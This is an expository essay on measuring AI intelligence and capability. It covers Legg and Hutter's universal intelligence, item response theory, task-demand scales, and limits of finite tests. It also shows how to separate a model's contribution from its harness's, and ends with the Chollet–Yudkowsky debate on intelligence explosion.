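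Anyone who knows an agent's first action can therefore push its score to the bottom of the scale by choosing weights under which that action leads to hell. This works even against AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to get the highest possible score under a given weighting. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any agent a program could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives a score close to the maximum. That machine puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent being scored acts as the chosen agent would, and sends it to hell as soon as it does anything else.

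A defender of the measure can reply that these machines are contrived. The proofs show that bad choices exist, but not that two sensible machines would often give different rankings of agents. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural one would be. One could require a short translation to some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid this by judging machines on how easily they can imitate one another, but the probability distribution he needed doesn't exist. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure depends on the choice of machine.

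Defenders can also build tests in which the choice of machine matters less. Legg and Hutter describe the C-Test, a 1998 test in which people or programs complete sequences such as a, d, g, j (the next letter is m). Each question has one explanation that is much simpler than the alternatives, so a modest change of machine shouldn't alter the right answer. This works well for a small test, but it means no longer trying to cover every environment. Legg and Hutter object that the C-Test measures only prediction, since the agent's actions don't affect what comes next.

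Other critics reject the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but argues against using Occam's razor to weight them. François Chollet prefers to define intelligence by how efficiently an agent learns new skills.

### Why equal weights don't help

When the number of problems is finite, giving them all the same weight instead of choosing which ones matter can't show which algorithm is more capable. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) explains that, by the *no-free-lunch theorems*, no algorithm does better than any other when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems of a given type.

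Suppose an agent watches four lights come on one after another, each either red or green. There are 16 possible sequences, all equally likely. After three reds, two sequences remain, one ending in red and one in green, so any prediction about the fourth light will be right half the time. An agent that looks for patterns therefore has no advantage over one that guesses. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) generalizes this result. If each unseen case can take *k* values, a learner that starts by treating all possible rules as equally likely still gives each value a probability of 1/*k*, however many other cases it has seen.

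The no-free-lunch theorems don't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, because it doesn't weight all environments equally. Legg and Hutter make this point in reply to some critics who concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* shows that some algorithms do outperform others once simpler problems get more weight.

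The uniform assumption is also strange, because it makes nearly every problem patternless. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), the chance that a random string of bits has a description at least *k* bits shorter than itself is at most 2^(1−*k*). For *k* = 20, this limit is about 1 in 524,000. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption absurd for real situations and argues that general learning requires only that the environment have some kind of structure.

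That answers the claim that general learning is impossible, but it doesn't settle how much mazes should count relative to card games. If all problems count equally, every agent scores the same, and any other weighting favours some agents over others. Any single ranking of general ability therefore depends on an assumption about which problems the agents will face.

### Describing tasks by what they demand

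Evaluators can avoid some of this difficulty by measuring how hard a task has to be before the agent fails, instead of averaging over tasks. *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with averages. An agent navigates to a reward in 50 of 100 trials. If evaluators add 1,000 trials with the reward directly in front of the agent and it passes them all, its success rate rises to about 95% (1,050 out of 1,100), but it is no better at navigating.

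Burnell and his colleagues suggest plotting the agent's success rate against trial difficulty. The agent's capability is the difficulty at which the curve drops. The 1,000 extra trials are all easy, so they don't change where the curve drops.

A single kind of difficulty often can't explain all of an agent's failures. Suppose two self-driving cars complete the same share of their journeys safely. One is almost perfect in clear weather but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog. The other occasionally crashes, seemingly at random. The overall success rate doesn't show that the first car could be a sensible choice somewhere with little fog, or that a buyer can't avoid the second car's failures by choosing when to drive.

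### Item response theory

*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates each question's difficulty and each person's ability together. It uses the formula that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues adapted for propensities, 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is ability and b is difficulty.

Suppose two agents each get 50% on different tests, with a = 1 for every question. The first agent's questions all have a difficulty of −1, and the second's all have a difficulty of 2. An agent gets half the questions right when its ability equals their difficulty, so the agents' abilities are −1 and 2. If they swapped tests, the second agent should get 1/(1 + e^(−3)), or about 95%, and the first only about 5%. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) points out that the ability estimates stay on a common scale even when models answer different questions, which plain pass rates don't.

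Task difficulties are usually estimated from the results of a group of test-takers. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) object that adding new systems to the group can change the estimated ability of the old ones. This is a particular nuisance in AI, where the group changes all the time.

The common scale also depends on assumptions. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, for example, that questions must work the same way for different groups of test-takers. They don't always do so even when the same models are tested in different languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examined how sharply each question in a mathematics benchmark separates strong models from weak ones (the *a* in the formula). The correlation between languages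 averaged only about 0.10, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a term to the formula for how well a particular model suits a particular question. Without such a term, a single ability score can hide that two models are good at different things.

### Working backwards from one agent's results

Burden and his colleagues propose a method that needs results from only one agent. Suppose an agent fails to fetch a reward from behind a wall. It may not understand that the reward still exists, may have forgotten where the reward was, or may be unable to get round the wall. If it does well on other tasks that require memory and navigation, the first explanation becomes more likely.

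To make such inferences systematic, evaluators can use a *measurement layout*, a statistical model of how a task's features and an agent's abilities combine to produce success or failure. They first infer which abilities would best explain the agent's results, then use those estimates to predict how it will do on a new task.

The researchers tried this on 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition first held in 2019 in which AI agents had to find rewards in a simulated arena. They chose 69 simple tasks and described each by the reward's size, distance and position relative to the agent. They assumed that success depended on navigation and vision, plus any preference for left or right and random noise. They multiplied the contributions of navigation and vision because neither is much use without the other. Without the noise, an agent with a 0.8 chance of handling the navigation and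 a 0.5 chance of handling the vision would succeed 40% of the time.

One agent, Juohmaru, passed 54% of the tasks and, as expected, did worse when rewards were small, far away or behind it. Another, Sparklemotion, passed 36%, but the features of the tasks explained its failures poorly. On a scale from 0 to 5.3, the method estimated Juohmaru's navigation ability at 2.50 and Sparklemotion's at 0.40. These estimates are rough, with a standard deviation of 1.08 for Juohmaru.

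The researchers also held back a fifth of the tasks and predicted agents' results on them from the results on the rest. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of the tasks, these predictions were more accurate than ones based on the agent's average score. The average already predicts well for an agent that nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

Nobody knew the competitors' true abilities, so the researchers ran a second test. One team invented 30 agents with known abilities and simulated their results on tests of *object permanence*, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. A second team tried to work out the abilities from the results and described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did especially well with agents that had object permanence but failed because of another weakness.

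It couldn't identify the "fraudsters", which imitated object permanence with simple strategies such as going to where they had last seen the reward. As in the chimpanzee experiments, only tasks on which a simple strategy fails can rule it out.

The second team also made mistakes when it left out a feature that mattered. One invented agent had object permanence only in tasks that involved cups. The layout didn't include the type of task, so the team concluded that the agent lacked object permanence altogether. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in the estimates of object permanence was 0.28 across all 30 agents and 0.13 across the 13 whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout.

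### Eighteen scales for language models

Designing each measurement layout takes a lot of work by someone who knows the subject. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to automate much of this for language models. They wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands, including logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge and the ability to understand other people's minds. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A language model reads each question and assigns it a level on each scale by following written descriptions and examples.

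For example, in one story Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away. A question about where Sally will look for it may be level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks this way, then used the results of 15 language models to estimate each model's ability on every scale. In their illustration with four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. These estimates don't depend on how other models did, unlike those from item response theory.

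Two of the scales cover things that make a question harder or easier without changing the skill it tests. One is how unusual the question is, since a model may have seen a common question in training. The other is volume, which matters because occasional slips add up, as in the Tower of Hanoi. A benchmark that bundles ten simple sums into one question could make a model look poor at arithmetic. The researchers separately rate how hard the answer is to guess, because a model can get multiple-choice questions right by luck.

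To predict new results, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple predictor for each model on the demand levels of past questions and whether the model had answered them correctly. They report that these predictors did better than ones that used the text of the questions, especially on new tasks and new benchmarks. We would expect this if the scales capture something general. But the predictors could still be wrong too often for high-stakes decisions. The study also used benchmark questions, so it is weaker evidence about agents that take many steps in a changing environment.

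For such agents, the environment affects what a task demands. An ARC-AGI-3 game requires much better note-taking in a harness that deletes the model's reasoning than in one that keeps it. Rating only the game would miss this difference, so evaluators need to rate the game and harness together, or estimate separate abilities for the model and the harness.

### How much can a finite test establish?

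Even with the right description of the tasks, evaluators can run only some of them. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, work out what the results on those tasks can show. They define a capability relative to a family of tasks, so on their account evaluators must say which tasks count before they can measure it.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know a model's average performance in each of *m* environments to within ε. If the environments have nothing in common, the number of tests she needs is proportional to *m*/ε². When ε is 0.05, *m*/ε² is 8,000 for 20 environments and 400,000 for 1,000.

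If the environments overlap, one test can provide evidence about several. The evaluator draws questions from a shared pool and reweights the results for each environment, so that a question twice as common there as in the pool counts double. The number of tests then grows with (1 + V) × log(*m*/δ)/ε². Here δ is the acceptable chance that the error exceeds ε, and V measures how far the environments differ from the best shared pool. With V = 1 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 4,800 for 20 environments and 7,900 for 1,000. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so the figures show how fast the number of tests grows rather than how many to run.

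If the harness is part of the test, a test in one harness is never also a test in another. The evaluator therefore has to test the model in every harness she wants to make a claim about, unless she has reason to think that results carry over.

A model's average performance is also easier to establish than the claim that it never makes a mistake. There are a trillion ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999,999. If a model adds only 1,000 of these pairs incorrectly, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of including at least one of them. Wu and colleagues prove that choosing the questions more cleverly doesn't solve this problem in general if the evaluator can see only the model's answers. The evaluator would need other information about the model, such as evidence that it uses a correct method of addition for every pair.

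These are worst-case results, and a real model's mistakes may be easier to find. But the proofs also assume that the evaluator knows the whole family of tasks in advance. A company that releases an agent to the public rarely knows everything its customers will ask the agent to do.

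## Can a result be divided between the agent and its environment?

Claude Opus 4.5 scores almost 10 points higher on SWE-bench Pro in one harness than in another, but it may not be possible to say how much of each score is due to the model and how much to the harness. Geneticists asked a similar question about genes and upbringing, and in 1974 the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* that it often has no answer. If two people build a wall by laying bricks side by side, we can divide the work between them by counting the bricks each laid, but we can't do this if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks.

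### Four plants in two soils

Lewontin's argument is easiest to follow with plants. Suppose a gardener grows four varieties in poor soil and in rich soil, and measures their heights in centimetres (invented numbers):

| Variety | Poor soil | Rich soil |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 |
| B | 24 | 34 |
| C | 20 | 40 |
| D | 30 | 30 |

For A and B, the effects of soil and variety add together. Rich soil makes both plants 10 cm taller, and B is 4 cm taller than A in either soil. C and D show an *interaction*, meaning the effect of the soil depends on the variety. Rich soil adds 20 cm to C and nothing to D, so no single figure describes its effect on both.

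Statisticians often divide the *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. Varieties C and D both average 30 cm across the two soils, so variety accounts for 0% of the variance, soil for 50%, and the interaction between them for the other 50%. Variety still matters, because a gardener with poor soil gains 10 cm by planting D instead of C.

Even when the effects of variety and soil add up, their shares of the variance depend on the sample. For A and B, soil accounts for 86% of the variance and variety for 14%. If the better soil added only 2 cm, variety's share would rise to 80%, although B would still be 4 cm taller than A. The 4 cm difference therefore applies to other soils as long as the effects keep adding up, but the 14% share doesn't. If variety and soil interact, neither figure applies to other soils.

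Real plants can behave like C and D. In the 1940s, the botanists Clausen, Keck and Hiesey planted cuttings from the same yarrow plants at three altitudes in California, and the order of their heights changed from site to site. A breeder who will keep growing the same varieties in the same range of soils can still use the shares, but Lewontin objects to treating them as facts about causes in general.

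### People who change employers

Researchers can't put copies of the same person in different environments, so they study people who move from one environment to another. Boris Groysberg and his colleagues followed 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Clients had ranked these analysts among the best in a magazine's annual poll. The researchers reported in a 2004 article that stars who changed banks did about 20% worse on average and hadn't recovered five years later. A 2008 paper by Groysberg, Lee and Nanda found that the drop was largest for analysts who moved alone or to a bank with weaker resources. Those who moved to a stronger bank, or brought teammates with them, showed no significant drop.

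Some of the drop may be chance, because banks like to hire an analyst after an exceptionally good year and an ordinary year usually follows. But analysts who moved to stronger banks had probably had good years too, and they kept up their performance. The results fit better with the idea that part of a star's success came from the bank and the team.

Some surgeons work at several hospitals during the same period, so the same surgeon's results can be compared across hospitals. Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano (2006) studied 203 heart surgeons who performed 38,577 bypass operations at 43 hospitals in Pennsylvania. Patients were more likely to survive if their surgeon had recently operated often at the same hospital. Recent operations at other hospitals made no significant difference. If practice had improved only the surgeon's own skill, it should have helped everywhere. Huckman and Pisano suggest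 that surgeons become familiar with a particular hospital's staff and equipment, so the benefit depends on the surgeon and the hospital together. Another possible explanation is that surgeons take more patients to the hospital where they already get the best results.

In Formula One, teammates drive similar cars and drivers often change teams, so a statistical model can estimate the contributions of both. *Formula for Success* (Bell and colleagues, 2016) did this for races from 1950 to 2014 and found that teams mattered about six times as much as drivers. Van Kesteren and Bergkamp later attributed about 88% of the variance in results from the 2014 to 2021 seasons to the team. These figures describe drivers who are all extremely good. If ordinary motorists raced the same cars, drivers would account for far more of the variance.

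The results of all three studies depend on who moves and why. Fast drivers tend to get fast cars, so much of the evidence that separates the driver's contribution from the car's comes from drivers who change teams. Analysts who expect to do badly elsewhere may stay where they are, so the average drop among movers may understate how much those who stay depend on their bank. Groysberg found that female stars did about as well after a move as before. He suggests that they had relied more on contacts outside the bank and had chosen their new employers more carefully. The first explanation is about the analysts' skills and the second is about how they chose to move, and we can't distinguish them from the change in performance alone.

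Economists check whether people's moves depend on how well a firm suits them by comparing the wage changes of people who move in opposite directions. If firm A pays everyone 10% more than firm B, people who move from B to A should gain about as much as people who move from A to B lose. If people move only to firms that suit them, both groups may gain. Card, Heining and Kline (2013) found that gains and losses were roughly equal among German workers, so a model that adds worker and firm effects describes those wages fairly well.

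### Three models in three harnesses

Evaluators of AI models don't have to wait for anyone to move, because they can run every model in every harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* describes an experiment of this kind on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness gave the model its whole history and didn't retry failed tool calls. The improved one summarised old steps, offered fewer tools and retried after errors. The full harness also made the model check its work at each step and could return it to an earlier state if it got stuck. The cells show the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs:

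| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

The nine scores have a variance of 19.04. Differences between the three model averages account for 0.56 of this (2.9%), differences between the three harness averages for 16.67 (87.6%), and the interaction between model and harness for the remaining 1.81 (9.5%). GLM-5.1 scored 65.5% in the full harness, but would have scored 63.2% if the two effects just added up (the overall average of 58.1, plus 0.1 for the model and 5.1 for the harness, with each figure rounded).

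The paper itself reports that variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. That ratio is much smaller than 87.6 to 2.9 because both variances include the interaction between harness and model.

Although the interaction accounts for only 9.5% of the variance, it determines which model wins. GPT-5.4 is best in the minimal harness, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one. The paper counts a reversal whenever two models swap places between two harnesses, and finds six in nine comparisons. Six is the maximum for three models and three harnesses, because each pair of models can swap places in at most two of its three comparisons. If two models swap between the first and second harnesses and again between the second and third, they are back in their original order.

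Moving from the improved harness to the full one raised GLM-5.1's score by 9 points and Kimi K2.6's by 1.5, the largest difference between models. The researchers argue that self-checking helps most when a model tends to be confident in wrong answers. That could explain the difference, but they don't report measuring whether GLM-5.1 was more overconfident than Kimi K2.6.

### How far can we trust the 88%?

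The researchers chose three models with almost identical scores on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), so the model's share was likely to be small. They disclose this and limit their claim to long tasks and models of similar ability. If we add a hypothetical fourth model that scores 20 points below the average of the other three in every harness, the model's share rises from 3% to 81% and the harness's share falls to 18%, although the original nine scores are unchanged.

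The shares also depend on which harnesses are included. The minimal harness is deliberately basic, and few companies would sell a product built on it. Excluding it lowers the harness's share from 88% to 71% and raises the interaction's share to 25%.

Some of the reversals also depend on very small margins. GLM-5.1 beats Kimi K2.6 in the minimal harness by half a point, or one success in 200 attempts, and Kimi K2.6 beats GPT-5.4 in the improved harness by the same margin. Both pairs tied in the first of the two runs, which leaves three reversals instead of six.

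Larger gaps may depend on which 100 tasks the researchers drew. GPT-5.4 leads Kimi K2.6 by 3 points in the minimal harness. If GPT-5.4 solved 8 tasks that Kimi K2.6 failed, and failed 5 that Kimi K2.6 solved, the lead would be weak evidence, because a fair coin lands heads at least 8 times in 13 throws about 29% of the time. The second run doesn't reduce this uncertainty much because it used the same tasks.

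The two runs' scores are also surprisingly close, never differing by more than one task in any of the nine cells. If ten of the 100 tasks each had a 50% chance of success, the scores would be that close in all nine cells only about once in 500 experiments. An independent repeat would be worthwhile and shouldn't be expensive, since all the runs together cost about $216.

There is much stronger evidence that the harness has a large effect than there is for the exact shares or the number of reversals. All three models improved at every step, by 8.5 to 13 points in total, and the pattern was the same in both runs.

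### A study that credits the model

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They ran three models in two harnesses more than 25,000 times in total, on tasks from eight scientific domains, such as identifying a molecule from its spectrum. They attribute 41.4% of the explained variance to the model and 1.5% to the harness.

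Strictly, the 41.4% reflects each model's reasoning ability, which the researchers estimated from a separate set of questions. Another 30.1% reflects the environment and how broad a problem it posed. Both figures are shares of the variance that the researchers' statistical model could explain, whereas the shares in the three-by-three grid are of all the variance.

The choice of models and harnesses probably explains most of the disagreement. The study tested GPT-4o from August 2024, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025 and the open model gpt-oss-120b, which differ greatly in ability. Its two harnesses were similar, both simple loops, though one had the model write out its reasoning before each action and the other used a structured format for calling tools. The grid instead compared similar models in unequal harnesses, so each result can be correct for its own sample.

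Ríos-García and colleagues go further and conclude that better harnesses alone can't repair the way these agents reason. A comparison of two similar harnesses is weak support for that. They have stronger evidence from an experiment in which they gave agents part of a successful earlier attempt. On the harder scientific problems, this helped only when the agents received nearly the whole solution. But a harness could help in ways they didn't try, such as by checking each conclusion against the evidence.

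### Evidence from larger sets of models

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports tests of models in several harnesses across nine benchmarks. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness built for programming and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both models scored 34 points lower in the general-purpose harness, so Claude's lead stayed at 22 points. A harness can therefore have a large effect without changing which of two models looks better. A third model, o4-mini, lost nearly 48 points, so the effect wasn't the same for every model.

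Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 runs from this leaderboard. They estimated how much of the variation in each benchmark came from tasks, models, harnesses and interactions. If we leave out the variation that involves tasks and the unexplained remainder, four of the benchmarks divide as follows:

| Benchmark | Models | Harnesses | Model's share | Harness's share | Interaction |
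|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 17 | 3 | 45% | 43% | 12% |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 34 | 3 | 37% | 58% | 5% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (programming) | 24 | 2 | 27% | 49% | 24% |
| Online-Mind2Web (web browsing) | 13 | 2 | 7% | 69% | 24% |

Even these figures are rough, because two or three harnesses are too few to estimate well how much harnesses vary in general. For SWE-bench Verified Mini, a more conventional statistical method applied to the same data attributes 65% to the model and 25% to the harness, which reverses their order.

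Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the model rankings from two harnesses would agree, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web, with an uncertainty range from almost 0 to 0.58 for the latter. So a ranking from one harness is fairly good evidence about the models on CORE-Bench Hard but poor evidence on Online-Mind2Web.

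The effect of a harness also depends on the task. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) kept the models the same but changed one instruction to tell the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A simple program then reminded it of the goal and told it to continue. Average scores on a set of maze puzzles rose in seven of eight comparisons, but changes on Terminal-Bench were small and mixed. In a separate experiment, practice mazes lowered GPT-5.5's scores but helped GPT-5.6 Sol at one of its two effort settings.

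### Can we add a model's ability to a harness's?

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) found that a method with no interaction between the model and the harness predicts results well. They took the item response theory formula, with *a* = 1, and replaced the agent's single ability, θ, with the sum of the model's ability and the harness's.

The formula was tested on combinations of model and harness that were left out when it was fitted, although the data included each model and each harness in other combinations. On SWE-bench Verified, it gave a randomly chosen success a higher predicted chance than a randomly chosen failure 93% of the time. The figure was 85% when using only each task's average success rate, and 95% for a version fitted with the test results included.

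This is good evidence that model and harness abilities roughly add up, but it doesn't contradict the reversals. The predictions succeed mostly by separating easy tasks from hard ones and strong agents from weak ones. A formula can do that well and still be wrong about which of two nearly equal models performs better in a particular harness.

The formula also shows that an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure performance. Suppose a task has difficulty 0 and a harness adds 1 to an agent's ability. A model with an ability of 0 improves from 50% to 73%, while one with an ability of 3 improves from 95% to 98%. The harness adds the same amount to both models' ability, but the weaker model gains far more percentage points. This may partly explain why Epoch AI found that harnesses matter most for weaker models. On SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score by up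 to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

A change of scale can't explain a real reversal in which of two models performs better. If a harness adds the same amount to every model's ability, the better model stays ahead in every harness on the same tasks. So if two models really swap places, the harness must affect them differently, whichever scale is used. Ge and colleagues warn that their formula may stop working as companies train more models alongside specialised harnesses.

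### One harness, full disclosure or a crossed design

The simplest remedy is to test every model in the same harness. The Center for AI Safety does this in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, where each model gets a harness that only lets it run terminal commands. Epoch AI also recommends a standard harness for comparing models, but suggests using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best current agents can do.

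A fixed harness shows which model does best in that harness. In the three-by-three grid, a different model won in each harness. The standard harness can also change. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI significantly upgraded its harness for that benchmark in February 2026, so older evaluations need to be rerun before their scores are compared with newer ones.

A second remedy is disclosure. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes that every score come with a "Harness Card" that lists the time and step limits, the tools, how the harness manages memory, when it retries, what it records, how it checks answers and what it allows the agent to do. A card lets readers see whether two scores came from similar conditions and helps them repeat a test, but it doesn't show how much any difference in conditions affected the scores. A company could also still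 try twenty harnesses and publish only the best score, unless it had to disclose the other nineteen.

The third remedy is a *crossed design*, which runs several models in each of several harnesses. It shows whether a model keeps its lead when the harness changes, and how large that lead is. The smallest version is a two-by-two grid of models and harnesses. ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra fill half of that grid, because the foundation did not run a second model in both harnesses on the same games.

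Of the three designs, only the crossed design can measure an interaction, and adding tasks doesn't make up for having too few harnesses. Suppose the real differences between models and the interaction between model and harness each have a variance of 1. With a single harness, the reliability of the ranking can't exceed 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, however many tasks the evaluator adds. With four harnesses, the limit is 1/(1 + 1/4), or 0.8. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings they studied by at most about 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

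Crossed designs cost more on large benchmarks. The runs that Hardy and colleagues analysed cost over $47,000 in total, although they estimate that about 14 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks would give a reasonably reliable ranking for around $8,000. Researchers also have to choose the harnesses, and there is no agreed way to sample them fairly. The results apply only to harnesses like the ones tested.

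Buyers of finished products have an easier task because they can compare complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular harness. Hardy and colleagues found that rankings of complete systems were much more reliable (0.94 to 0.99) than rankings of models (0.15 to 0.84). A company choosing between two coding products can run both on a sample of its own work and buy the one that does better.

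## How far does the environment limit intelligence itself?

A harness can limit a model's test score. François Chollet, who designed the ARC benchmarks, has argued that the environment also limits how intelligent any agent can become. His 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* uses this argument against the idea that an AI slightly better than people at designing AI would build a better one, which would build a better one still, until machines far surpassed us.

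Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has written about the possibility of an intelligence explosion since the 1990s. He answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He tried to show only that Chollet's arguments don't rule out an explosion, not that one will happen.

### Is every mind built for one setting?

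Chollet's first premise is that intelligence is always specialised, as an octopus's is for being an octopus and a human's is for being human. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days, because it is built for a body with hands that grab and eyes in a moving head. He also cites the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that general intelligence doesn't exist. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson dismissed this use of the theorem on his blog because the theorem concerns only random problems.

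Yudkowsky uses coin flips to show how one method can be more general than another in a world with patterns. One forecaster always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin with that bias but poor for most others. A second uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. It starts at 50% and gets close to any coin's true bias within a few hundred flips. But if 16 flips alternate, starting with heads, the rule still gives heads a chance of 9/18, or 50%, while a person would expect heads next. The person can spot both bias and alternation, so her method is the most general of the three, although it wouldn't help with a fair coin.

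Chollet is right that no mind suits every possible setting, but some minds suit far more settings than others. People have walked on the Moon, although nobody's ancestors lived there. Yudkowsky accepts that the brain's movement area might never adapt to eight arms, but he thinks people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, much as they learn to fly planes. Any mind needs some experience of a new body or setting, but we can't infer from this whether an AI would need three days or three decades.

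### Ability stored in culture and tools

The second premise is that most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. Chollet says that children who grow up in the wild can't acquire language later, though he admits the evidence is scarce. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", the broader ability to solve problems using technology.

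Yudkowsky replies that children have always grown up around other people, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop without them. Human brains' need for culture therefore doesn't show that every possible mind needs it.

He also points to the game of Go, which people learn from strong players and records of past games. The program AlphaGo began with such records. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero started with none, played against itself for three days and became far better than any human.

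This is good evidence that an AI can sometimes do without knowledge that human experts depend on. But AlphaGo Zero still needed an environment, and Go is an unusually convenient one because its rules are exact and a computer can play and score a whole game almost at once. An AI testing whether a drug works would have to wait for a trial. Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between Go and the problems people solve in general. Even if he is right, learning by self-play would be much slower where each result takes months.

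### Why don't gifted people take over the world?

Chollet's third premise is that circumstances limit what a gifted individual achieves. He argues that if the brain were decisive, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power, and most of them don't. In an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he similarly says that the brain isn't the bottleneck on what very clever people achieve.

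Yudkowsky answers that human brains are too alike for this comparison to show much. Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's, and he couldn't have been born with a complex new mental mechanism. If a mechanism needs ten inherited parts and half the population has each one, only about one person in 1,000 gets all ten (0.5¹⁰).

Yudkowsky prefers to compare humans with chimpanzees. Both live in the same physical world, but nobody concludes that humans can't build rockets because the cleverest chimpanzee doesn't. Culture, which Chollet could offer as the explanation for the difference, isn't enough without a suitable brain. The chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky grew up with a human family and never learned grammar. If Chollet is right about children who grow up in the wild, a suitable brain also needs culture. Both matter because they depend on each other, like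 the bricklaying and the mortar in Lewontin's example.

Many talented people never get the chance to use their talent, so the premise still holds for people as they are now. But it doesn't show that a mind that differed from ours much more than Einstein's did would achieve no more than a clever person does.

### How much can one slow step hold back?

Chollet concludes that no single AI will design one greater than itself. He thinks civilisation as a whole will do this gradually, because when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks. He adds that science has progressed at a roughly constant rate even though scientists keep getting better tools. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science but blames the way people organise it. He also points out that the world economy has grown exponentially for a long time because people work around bottlenecks.

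One of his thought experiments makes the disagreement easier to assess. If AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but still had to run their experiments on ordinary computers, he guesses that progress might be 50 times faster. That is about right if waiting for experiments takes up only 2% of the researchers' time today and everything else becomes 1,000 times faster. But progress can't even double in speed if waiting takes up half their time.

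An enormous improvement can still be very large after a bottleneck removes most of it. Chollet's conclusion holds only if the slow steps make up a large share of the work, and neither he nor Yudkowsky measured that share.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Two years later, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) built his concern about surroundings into a definition of intelligence. He defined it as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience.

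Chollet wanted to account for these things because developers can raise a system's skill, without making it more intelligent, by giving it more knowledge or practice. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, had 45,000 years' worth of practice and beat top players. Yet within days of its public release, players below champion level found ways to beat it reliably. It could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Chollet points out that even a huge table of situations and good responses could play a video game expertly, if its makers could generate enough examples.

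His framework separates the system that learns from the skill it produces:

1. The system practises on situations from a task and gets feedback on its responses.
2. It produces a *skill program*, which is a frozen version of what it can now do on that task.
3. The evaluator tests the skill program on new situations.
4. The evaluator judges the system by how much skill it gained from its prior knowledge and practice, and by how hard it was to get from that practice to the test.

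Suppose two systems both score 80% on a new game, one after 10 hours of practice and the other after 10,000. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent in Chollet's sense. If the first system's developers had built a strategy for the game into it, the comparison would be unfair. Chollet therefore wants tests to rely only on knowledge people seem to be born with, about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

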